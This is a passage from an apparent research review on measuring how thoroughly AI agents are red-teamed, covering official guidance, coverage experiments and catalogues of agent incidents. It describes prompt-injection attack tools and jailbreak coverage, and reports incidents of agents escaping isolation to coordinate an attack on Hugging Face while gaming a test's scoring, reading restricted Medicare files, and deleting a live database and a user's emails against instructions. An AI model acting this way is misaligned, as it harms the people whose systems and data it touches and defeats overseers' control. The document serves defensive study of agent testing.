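Developers' results fall somewhere in between. The figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 specify the type of environment, the number of attempts and, for the graphical environment, the absence of safeguards. This is much better than a bare success rate, but the quoted figures alone don't show how many different scenarios and attack goals each rate is based on, so readers can't calculate coverage from them.

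### What official guidance asks for

OWASP AI Exchange gives the most direct advice on coverage. Its guide recommends that testers state which layers of the system they tested, how deeply, and with how many test inputs. The layers are the model's reasoning, the execution of tool calls, the infrastructure, and communication between agents. For an agent that retrieves documents, testers should also state which document sources and access boundaries they covered. They should report each finding with steps to reproduce it and the share of attempts in which it recurred. The guide is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a formula for the coverage figure.

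Government guidance has concentrated on kinds of testing other than red-teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of models and agents. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark was built to measure, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft also suggests publishing results for individual test items alongside the averages and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

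Results for individual items are especially useful for coverage because, unlike an average, they let readers apply their own weights, drop threats that don't concern them, or recalculate the figure against another list.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published guidance in July 2026. The guidance tells evaluators to specify the scope of their measurements and acknowledge anything they exclude, which is close to a requirement to report coverage. It formally leaves out red-teaming and tests of agents, but it says that many of its practices also apply to agents.

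NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) addresses highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. Its ten voluntary practices, published in October, concern incidents during training and evaluation. They include notifying the government and sharing information publicly after an incident, but none covers how much of an agent's behaviour evaluators tested. More specific US guidance may follow. In January, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) requested evidence on the security of AI agents, partly to help CAISI develop ways to measure it.

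Two projects in neighbouring areas suggest what a coverage report might look like. *STREAM* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes a three-page template and criteria that outsiders can use to judge whether a report is detailed enough. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts. ARIA, a NIST programme described in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, arranges its results in a tree, so evaluators can start from a summary and then examine its parts.

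The office assistant's testers could fit their main coverage results into a short table (all entries are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threats | Ten on the team's own list: 7 attempted, 5 reached, 3 with failures |
| Tools | 6 of 8 called during an attack; share file and pay invoice not attacked |
| Paths | 22 different sequences of tool names in 40 trajectories; 15 seen once, 4 seen twice |
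| Length | No trajectory longer than 10 steps |
| Excluded | Hostile instructions in calendar invitations |

A customer who plans to let the assistant pay invoices could see from the second row that these tests provide no evidence about attacks on payments, but an attacker could see this too. The team might therefore publish the totals and share the names of untested tools only with customers and auditors until it has tested them.

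## Experiments on whether higher coverage finds more failures

A customer who reads that testers attacked six of an assistant's eight tools will probably assume that attacking all eight would have found more problems. That assumption is justified only if test sets with higher coverage tend to find more failures. Researchers have studied this at length for ordinary software, with mixed results. There are only a few relevant experiments on agents, and most measure something slightly different.

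### What a fair test needs

To learn whether tool coverage predicts how many failures a set of tests finds, the office assistant's testers could make 20 copies of the assistant and plant one fault in each (all figures for the assistant are invented). One copy might lack the instruction to ask before sharing a file outside the company, and another might have a payment tool that no longer checks the payee. The testers would write 400 tests and run each one on the original and on every faulty copy, which takes 400 × 21 = 8,400 runs. A test detects a fault if the faulty copy fails it and the original passes.

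The testers can use these recorded results to evaluate 1,000 random sets of 40 tests without rerunning any. For each set, they calculate tool coverage from the original assistant's logs and count how many of the 20 faults at least one test detected. If sets with higher coverage usually detect more faults, tool coverage is a useful metric for this assistant.

Because the number of planted faults is known, testers can calculate what share of them a set of tests found. They can't do this in ordinary testing, where the total number of failures is unknown. But planted faults are only a stand-in for real ones. *AgentAssay* defines ways to plant faults in an agent's prompt, tools, model and context window. It assumes that tests which detect these simple faults will also detect complex ones, and acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this for agents at scale.

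The coverage score also has to be independent of the failures. Failure coverage isn't, because it rises by definition whenever testers find a new kind of failure. The same is true of the number of working attack techniques, which Damianakis and Psounis use to compare attackers. Path coverage can also depend on failures, because a successful prompt injection often makes an agent call its tools in an order that nobody has seen before, which adds a new path. Using the original assistant's logs avoids most of this problem.

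Finally, a comparison needs many test sets. Comparing one high-coverage set with one low-coverage set would reveal very little, because chance alone can produce large differences. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes 28 runs of an automated search for attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Changing only the random seed (the number that determines a program's chance choices) made the outcomes vary eightfold.

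### Why the size of a test set matters

Adding a test to a set can't reduce the number of tools covered or the number of faults detected, and it often raises both. Large sets will therefore tend to have high coverage and find many faults, even if coverage has no value of its own. Four of the office testers' sets might look like this:

| Test set | Tests | Tools attacked | Planted faults detected |
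|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 20 |
| B | 10 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 20 |
| C | 40 | 7 of 8 | 12 of 20 |
| D | 40 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 20 |

Across all four sets, the correlation between tools attacked and faults detected is 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. But B covered more tools than A without detecting more faults, and D covered more than C with the same result. The number of tests fully explains this pattern.

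Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, looked for this effect in five Java programs with between 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code. A tool planted thousands of small faults in each program, for example by reversing a condition or removing a call. The researchers then drew random sets from the tests that the programs' developers had written. They made 1,000 sets of three tests, 1,000 sets of ten, and so on up to 3,000 tests where a program had enough, for 31,000 sets in total.

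When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test sets, coverage had a moderate to high correlation with the share of faults detected. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. The number of tests had a moderate to very high correlation with faults detected, according to the conclusions quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021). Stricter kinds of coverage, which require tests to try each branch or each combination of conditions, were no more informative than a count of the statements run. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage can help developers find under-tested parts of a program but shouldn't be a quality target.

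Their method may understate the first of those uses. Some planted changes have no effect on what a program does, and checking thousands of them by hand would take too long, so the researchers assumed that any change the developers' full set of tests missed was harmless and left it out. In Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, this removed 9,630 of 27,565 changes (35%). The developers' tests ran only 67% of that program's statements, so some of the removed changes were probably real faults in code that no test had run, which is the kind of fault that low coverage should warn testers about.

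The earlier literature was mixed as well. Of the 12 studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed, eight found some relation between coverage and fault detection that didn't depend on test suite size. Several found it only at very high coverage. In one, fault detection didn't improve until coverage reached 80%, and even then the gain was small.

### A reply from one of the same researchers

Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues in disputing this way of handling size. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), they argue that size is neither a confounder nor something that experimenters should fix in advance. They call comparisons within groups of equal-sized random sets unrealistic.

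Developers add a test because something is still uncovered and don't usually draw a fixed number of tests at random, so the size of the set depends partly on the coverage they want. Random sets of equal size may also differ little in coverage, which makes any relation between coverage and failures found harder to detect.

The reply reviews four studies whose results appear to conflict. One compared 250 Java projects and found that coverage strongly predicted the detection of planted faults, and that size did not improve the prediction once coverage was in the model. This result and Inozemtseva and Holmes's could both be right, because this study compared different projects, whereas theirs compared sets of tests for the same program.

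Chen, Gopinath and colleagues also worked with 231 real faults. For each fault, they built 100 test sets by adding tests until the set reached the highest available code coverage, and another 100 by adding tests until the set detected every planted fault it could. The sets built to detect planted faults were more likely to detect the real fault, but they were also substantially larger, so this comparison alone can't show which goal is better. Their proposed method accounts for size in the analysis instead of fixing it beforehand, and compares both goals with random selection.

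The disagreement matters less to a team with a limited budget. The office testers mainly need to know whether 40 tests chosen to raise coverage find more failures than 40 chosen at random. Because agent trajectories vary so much in length, the two sets should also match in number of tool calls or in cost.

### Faults on lines that tests have already run

In early 2026, an AI agent found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a media library used in much other software. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), citing Anthropic, reports that automated fuzzers had run the vulnerable line more than five million times without flagging it. Line coverage counts a line as fully covered after its first run, but a faulty line may go wrong only with particular values, or in a way that the testing tool doesn't register.

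The same thing happens when AI agents repair code. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven coding agents and confirmed 170 cases in which the agent's code passed the available checks but contained a vulnerability. In one case, an agent had to fix a program that put outside input into a system command. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests ran that command with harmless input and passed.

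*SWE-Test* also provides some evidence in favour of coverage. Shi and colleagues gave five models 12 hours on each of 11 C and C++ programs that a fuzzer had already tested for 72 hours. Each model tried to reach code that the fuzzer had missed and to find bugs along the way. The coverage gain is the share of the remaining uncovered code that the model reached, averaged over four ways of counting code:

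| Model | Average coverage gain | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 31% | 7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30% | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25% | 0 |

The two rankings are nearly the same, and every model had the same amount of time. But a more capable model may both reach more code and recognise more bugs, so the extra coverage may not be what led to the bugs. The relation between coverage and bugs also varies by program. In QuickJS, which accounts for half of the 18 detections, bug counts followed coverage closely. In CPython, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest coverage gain (33%) but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview gained 22% and found two. These results come from agents testing ordinary programs, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of agents.

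### AgentAssay's claim about agents

*AgentAssay* makes the most direct claim that coverage of an agent predicts failures. If one test set scores at least as high as another on all five of the paper's coverage measures (tools, paths, states, boundaries and models), it should detect at least as many distinct faults on average, "under mild regularity conditions on the fault distribution". The paper compares this to a "well-established" link in traditional software testing, but the experiments on Java programs suggest that the link is weaker than the paper implies.

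A test set with higher tool coverage doesn't always find more faults, even when other measures are equal. Suppose one office test set attacks six tools but misses share file and pay invoice, while another attacks five tools including those two. The first has higher tool coverage, and the two sets could score the same on everything else. If most of the assistant's faults involve sharing files and paying invoices, the second set will probably find more of them. The first set is certain to find at least as many faults if it contains every test in the second, but that is because it adds tests without removing any, which has little to do with coverage.

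The paper says its experiments validate the claim. The section it points to reports how reliably the software recorded trajectories, how many tokens the models used and how long they took, but doesn't compare coverage with faults. A later experiment couldn't make that comparison either, because the agents passed every test in every scenario, leaving no failures to predict. It did detect changes in the agents' behaviour from patterns in their trajectories, but it didn't relate those changes to coverage.

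The March 2026 version describes experiments with deliberately introduced faults as "in preparation". These experiments could supply the missing evidence if they compare many test sets of similar cost and report how many faults each one detects. Until then, the claim that higher coverage finds more failures is a reasonable hypothesis, and a team that uses the overall coverage score to approve releases is relying on it.

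### Attack techniques and retrained models

The experiment that compared defences produced from two collections of attacks comes closer to testing a coverage measure on agents. Two tools, which Zorz names as PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence.

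The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and then tried three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. With the most successful attack, they hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 11.

PISmith therefore had about twice the failure coverage, if each practice task counts as an item, and still produced the weaker defence. Its collection was also less repetitive in the simplest sense, with about 19 attacks for each task it broke, compared with about 23 for RL-Hammer. The researchers suspect another kind of repetition, in which a tool finds one trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, and reuses it across tasks.

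Both tools had checks meant to prevent this, but the checks compared the wording of attacks. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers instead sorted the working attacks by technique and counted how many techniques each collection contained as training went on. Both tools added few new techniques after the early part of training.

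The comparison is good evidence that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to their value. It is weaker evidence that technique coverage matters, because the two tools differ in many ways besides the variety of their attacks. A fairer test would use a single tool to produce two sets of 4,000 attacks, one with many techniques and one with few, and retrain the same model on each set.

The final test was also small. If the results for the two copies are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the set-ups may share some weaknesses. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the unprotected model, so the hijacking rates are probably much higher than they would be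 on randomly selected tasks.

### Rewarding new techniques

Zorz also describes PIPETTE, which the same researchers built to encourage variety. Its attack tool receives a larger reward for a success if the technique is new to it. PIPETTE then trains the agent to judge before each action whether it helps with the user's task. Standard attacks from AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers that kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks across three models.

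The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%, so the training didn't make it reluctant to act. This comparison matters because an agent can also resist attacks by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious.

These are strong results for a defence, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from covering more techniques, because PIPETTE changed both the attacks and what the agent learned to do about them. Training with the action check but without the extra reward would help separate the two.

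Other attempts to reward variety have had uneven results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that received a higher reward for successful attacks that differed from a set of reference attacks. The difference was calculated from numerical representations of the text, so it isn't the same as a difference in technique. In one set-up, the extra reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of goal used in training and raised it on unfamiliar ones, which is consistent with variety helping an attacker find failures in new areas. In another set-up, with different models, adding the reward made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

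*Large Empirical Case Study* found that extra rewards consistently made its search worse. Some versions almost stopped exploring, and one produced 18 apparent attacks, all of them false. The study used a different search method from PIPETTE, so it doesn't contradict PIPETTE's results, but it does show that rewarding novelty doesn't guarantee more real failures.

### Coverage of the requirements in a prompt

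The best-controlled recent experiment concerns code that language models write. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how many of a prompt's requirements a set of tests checks. In its example, a prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. If a model's code omits the last requirement, two ordinary tests would run every line, giving 100% statement coverage, without revealing the omission. A test with n greater than m would reveal it without running any new lines.

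To decide which requirements a test covers, the researchers show a language model the prompt and the test and ask whether the test follows from the prompt. They measure how surprised the model is by the answer "yes", where a lower probability means more surprise. They then adjust the model's internal attention so that it focuses more on one requirement, and measure again. If H is the surprise at first and Hᵢ is the surprise with the focus on requirement i, the test covers that requirement when:

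Hᵢ − H < τ

The threshold τ is zero or slightly negative, so that tiny random changes don't count. Prompt coverage is the fraction of requirements that at least one test covers. The calculation doesn't use the code, so it can't depend on where the faults are.

Tambon and colleagues compared this score with known faults in Python programs that a model had written for two collections of programming problems, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Their statistical model included the number of tests, so it could separate the effect of coverage from that of size. It also allowed the effect of coverage to change as the sets grew. They calculated coverage with two different language models:

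| Problems | Model that calculated coverage | Rise in the chance of detecting a fault |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 39 percentage points |
| HumanEval+ | Gemma3 | 15 percentage points |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 percentage points |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemma3 | 9 percentage points |

Each figure is the estimated effect of going from no coverage to full coverage with only three tests. The effect shrank as the test sets grew, and on LiveCodeBench it disappeared in larger sets, which already detected most faults. So coverage improved fault detection beyond the effect of set size here, but mostly when there were few tests, as there usually are when red-teaming agents.

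In a second experiment, a small model wrote extra tests for programs with faults that the existing tests had missed. When told which requirements lacked coverage, the model wrote tests that detected 43 of 88 faults (49%) on HumanEval+ and 39 of 68 (57%) on LiveCodeBench. When shown which lines of code lacked coverage, it wrote tests that detected 16 of 88 (18%) and 16 of 68 (24%).

Much of that gap came from whether the tests flagged the faults they triggered. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage made 54 of the faulty programs behave differently from correct ones, but flagged only 16 of them. The model had been given the faulty code and may have used that code's output as the expected answer. The tests guided by the prompt made 81 programs misbehave and flagged 43. They therefore did better because they had both better coverage and a better standard for judging the output.

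Testers could try to adapt the method to agents, whose instructions also contain requirements, such as "ask before paying a new supplier". But Tambon and colleagues tested short Python functions with clear specifications. An agent's test unfolds over many steps, and a hostile email could lead the agent to break a rule that an ordinary test had apparently covered. Calculating coverage also requires access to a model's internal attention, although that model doesn't have to be the one under test.

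### Coverage from a model's internal activity

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage inside the model under test. Older methods for small neural networks count how many units become active during testing. These methods are too slow for most language models, and any change of topic can activate new units, even if the change is unrelated to safety.

RACC first records the model's internal activity on a small collection of harmful prompts. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the main directions in which that activity varies. For a new prompt x, the strength of the activity along direction j is:

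fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the list of numbers describing the model's activity on the prompt, μ is its average over the original harmful prompts, and vⱼ is the direction. RACC combines these strengths into six coverage scores, some for individual directions and others for combinations. A set of prompts that all activate the same direction should score lower than a set that activates many.

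Wei and colleagues wanted coverage scores that increase with effective jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce harmful output) but not with harmless prompts or rewordings of the same prompt. They tested RACC and the older measures on sets of prompts built to differ in these respects, and report that only RACC behaved as intended.

Many coverage measures lack this useful check. For example, the office assistant's path coverage could rise if a reworded email made the assistant search its files in a different order. But the third property means the scores are designed to rise with effective jailbreaks, so a link between coverage and successful jailbreaks isn't an independent finding. Testing the scores on a new set of failures that weren't used to design or adjust them would give better evidence.

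RACC also concerns prompts to chat models. An agent's harmful action may come from an ordinary request followed by a misleading tool result, and a collection of harmful prompts would not include that request. To apply RACC to agents, testers would need to record the model's internal activity at each step, which they can't do if they rent a model and see only its output.

### The evidence for each measure

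Experiments with changed environments and longer histories support two of the agent measures in a different way. They found failures that simpler tests couldn't have reached, such as those caused by instructions lost in compaction. This is a good reason to include such tests, but it doesn't show that a team testing on twice as many websites or a wider range of history lengths will find more failures for the same cost.

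The closest experiments for each measure are:

| Measure | What researchers compared it with | Main limit as a test of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack techniques | Robustness of models retrained on the attacks, in the PIPETTE study | The two collections differed in size and came from different tools |
| Tools | Faults in theory only, in *AgentAssay* | No measurements of the relation |
| Harness code | Planted faults in ten open-source agents | The projects and their test sets differed in size |
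| Action sequences | Harmful actions induced by VeriGrey, with and without feedback from tool calls | Removing the feedback also removed the record of those calls |
| Environments | Failure rates in different domains and harnesses | No comparison of narrow and varied test sets at equal cost |
| Trajectory length | Failure rates with more turns or after compaction | No comparison of short and long test sets at equal cost |
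| Safety rules | Failures that survived a benchmark's rules, in SafeAudit | The same failures determine the score |
| Requirements in a prompt | Known faults in generated Python code, by Tambon and colleagues | No tests of agents |
| Internal activity | Sets of repeated, harmless and effective prompts, by Wei and colleagues | Chat prompts only, and a score designed to favour effective attacks |

Only the prompt-coverage experiment combines known faults, a control for size and a score calculated without using the faults. VeriGrey's comparison is probably the most informative for agents because each version had the same limit of 100 runs per campaign.

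## Comparing coverage measures with recorded agent incidents

Incident records might show whether a coverage measure points to the failures that happen in real use, which planted-fault experiments can't show because experimenters choose the faults. Testers can describe each incident in the terms the coverage measures use, then check whether their earlier tests covered the same items.

Suppose the office assistant, 60 steps into a year-end job, pays a supplier's invoice twice (the incident and all figures for the assistant are invented). Its testers might code the incident like this:

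| Measure | Code for the incident | Had the 40 test trajectories touched it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat list | Tool misuse | Yes |
| Tools | Pay invoice | Called, but never attacked |
| Sequence | Read mail, then pay invoice | Yes, in an ordinary run |
| Environment | A real bank | No, only a simulated one |
| Length | 60 steps | No, the longest test had 10 |

In this incident, the environment and length measures showed a gap in testing, but the threat list and sequence measures did not. One incident isn't enough to show which measures are useful. Testers would need to check across many incidents whether failures are more common in untested items than in tested ones, adjusting for how often the assistant is used in each.

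### What the registry contains

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. The catalogue is intended partly for checking what evaluations cover. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source the researchers retrieved and an exact supporting quotation. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source, so the researchers left them out of the statistics.

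A record can concern an agent that acted, an AI system that was a target, or a person who acted on an AI system's output. It must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. The registry therefore leaves out deepfakes and most jailbreaks that only produce text. It separates real harm, where someone suffered an actual consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible:

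| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The last two rows hold more than half of the records but only five of the 184 cases of real harm. A team that copied the registry's overall mix into its test plan would mostly test for things researchers had shown to be possible.

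The second row shows what tests miss when they always include an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, one of the prompt-injection benchmarks discussed earlier. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases cover three of the registry's 12 kinds of system (25%) if its simulated tools count as office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Otherwise they cover only one (8%), because every case runs in the same generic harness. All the cases use indirect prompt injection, one of the registry's eight families of cause, and none tests a failure without an attacker.

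The contrast is sharper in a second catalogue, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and analysed 199 of them. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker. The most common causes of harm were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, and taking high-impact actions without a check.

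### Why a code for every incident isn't enough

Kumar and colleagues gave at least one code from OWASP's agentic top ten to all 451 records within that list's scope. The 36 records outside its scope mostly concern perception and planning failures in physical machines. The 451 records have 964 codes, an average of 2.1 each, and only 101 have a single code. The researchers warn against treating the number of records in each category as a measure of risk, because the categories overlap and automatic rules assigned many of the codes.

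A team could test all ten categories and still miss failures that occur in practice, because the categories are very broad. In the registry's coding rules, "tool misuse" means any unsafe use of a legitimate tool within the agent's privileges, and "rogue agents" includes harmful behaviour outside its authorised scope. Those two definitions alone include much of the harm an agent could do. Paying an invoice twice, deleting a database and sending a file to the wrong person could all be tool misuse, and a single test of any of them would cover the category. Fitting every incident into a category therefore doesn't show which tests were missing.

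Narrower items would help, but the incident records often lack the detail needed to use them. The registry's field for the agent's tool access is marked "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 of them the sources don't establish how the safeguards performed. The published coding scheme has no field for the order of tool calls or trajectory length. Researchers can therefore use the registry to check coverage of threats and kinds of system, but they would have to investigate each case in detail to check coverage of tools, call sequences or trajectory length.

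### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

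According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the isolated environment beforehand. Several coverage measures could also have looked complete. Tool coverage would have been 100% if one agent had used all its tools in testing, whether one agent or 1,200 ran at once. The criterion for handovers between agents would have had nothing to test, since isolated agents have no permitted handovers. Even a threat list with an item for communication between agents might not have helped, because in the registry's version of the OWASP list that item covers faked, intercepted or altered messages, and these agents were mostly sending each other messages they meant to send.

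Counting every pair of the 1,200 agents as a forbidden channel would give 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 channels, far too many to test. It would be more practical to count only the services that more than one agent can reach. For each service, testers could leave a message from one agent and see whether another responds.

Measuring coverage by trajectory length could have shown a gap in testing. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Tests of ordinary length would have missed much of this range. Listing internal evaluations as a separate environment could also have shown a gap, because the company hadn't applied its product safeguards there. In later tests, using ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure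 more than a hundredfold.

None of the measures described so far separates tasks the agent can finish from tasks it can't. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this evaluation. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Testers could have grouped the tasks this way and checked the agent's behaviour on both groups.

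Wang and colleagues recreated the first step on a small scale, with 70 agents running an older, smaller model. Half the agents couldn't finish their task because another agent held the key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for their key. When it listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted. The experiment shows that testers can check for unplanned communication without running a thousand agents, though it didn't recreate the attack.

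### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent doing a health research task in June accessed data on an Australian Medicare portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the data included public and non-public files. The prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

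Tool coverage would probably have looked complete, because a visit to any website counts as using a browser. A permission matrix that allows the browser doesn't distinguish between a public page and a restricted file. Testing on many websites wouldn't have helped either if they contained only public material. Prompt-injection tests could also have missed the problem, since an agent can reach restricted data during an ordinary research task without any hostile instruction.

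Testers could have found the gap with a more detailed inventory, like the office assistant's 24 combinations of acting tool, data type and approval, if it had also covered reading tools. They could then have checked whether they had tried reading restricted data without approval.

Wang and colleagues built a simulated portal from public accounts of the incident and ran five current models in it and in control versions without the hazard blamed for the breach. The agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of the 30 control sessions. A single well-chosen test could therefore have revealed a similar weakness, although the simulation can't confirm what happened in the original case.

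### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

The registry also contains failures in everyday use. In record AIR-2025-0061, a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a company's live database in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes.

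Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a database shared between development and the live site. In their reconstruction, an agent erases live records when it runs the project's tests to check a repair. Current models did this in about half of the sessions, but never in 15 control sessions with a separate test database.

Tool and sequence coverage would almost certainly have looked complete, because coding agents routinely edit code and then run tests. Adding more projects would have revealed the gap only if at least one shared its database with a live site. An environment measure that recorded database sharing could have shown that nobody had tested it.

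A 2026 case is closer to the office assistant. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary, the agent ignored her commands. Wang and colleagues instead report that when the agent's harness compacted its history, the agent lost her instruction to only suggest deletions.

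These explanations point to different missing tests. If the agent ignored an instruction it could still see, a short test might have revealed the problem. If compaction removed the instruction, a short test would have missed the problem, but comparing trajectory lengths could have shown the gap in coverage. Someone coding the incident would need the agent's trajectory to tell which explanation is right.

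### Hindsight can always find a gap

After an incident, investigators can nearly always find some category that testers missed. The office team covered 70% of its threat list, 75% of its tools and an estimated 44% of its paths. Suppose future incidents were spread evenly over the items in each set, and the three measures were independent. The share of incidents that fell in at least one untested item would be:

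1 − (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.44) = 77%

The team would find an apparent coverage gap behind three-quarters of its incidents even if coverage were unrelated to failure. Investigators can also invent a category after an incident. "Databases shared with a live site" is now an obvious item for a coverage list, but few testers may have thought of it before the Replit deletion.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings before the break-in. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. In late June, staff investigating a security alert found similar activity and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. They are evidence that OpenAI could have recognised the problem sooner, but not that a coverage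 score would have revealed it.

A fair check would use coverage reports that teams had dated and finalized before the incidents occurred. Reviewers who didn't know which runs ended in harm would classify incidents and ordinary runs together, using only the categories in those reports. If the incidents were concentrated in untested categories, hindsight couldn't explain the pattern.

Wang and colleagues' controls test only whether the blamed cause contributes to the harm. Across 108 reconstructions, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. But 51 of the reconstructions produced no harm in these main runs, so some explanations remain uncertain for current models. Even when a cause is confirmed, testers may not have been able to reasonably anticipate it.

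### Which incidents become public

The two catalogues differ widely in the share of incidents that had no attacker. In the registry, 81 records involve real harm from the actions of a generative AI agent, and 34 of those (42%) had no attacker. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, the share is 62 of 72 (86%). Differences in what they include probably explain much of the gap. The registry includes misuse and goes back to 2022, whereas Wang and colleagues start in 2025, exclude agents with malicious owners and count attack campaigns separately. Depending on which catalogue it used, a team could justify devoting most of its testing effort to failures without attackers, or less than half.

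A few prolific publishers also strongly affect the registry's harm rate. One website is the main source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues add that successful safeguards are seldom reported. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

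Other incidents become public late. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach. The government announced the breach in late September, so a check against the registry's September 5 version would have missed it, even though it was already three months old.

Published accounts can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked their 253 records against the most detailed sources available, corrected 76, and found that the sources contradicted two. In one of those two, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

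Organisations could reduce this selection by reporting every incident that meets agreed criteria, including near misses. A proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations would require participants to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). The Decoder reports that METR also wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what reports on agent security incidents should contain. To check coverage, investigators would need the trajectory, the agent's permissions and a list of the tests the team had run beforehand.

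### Incidents without a record of use

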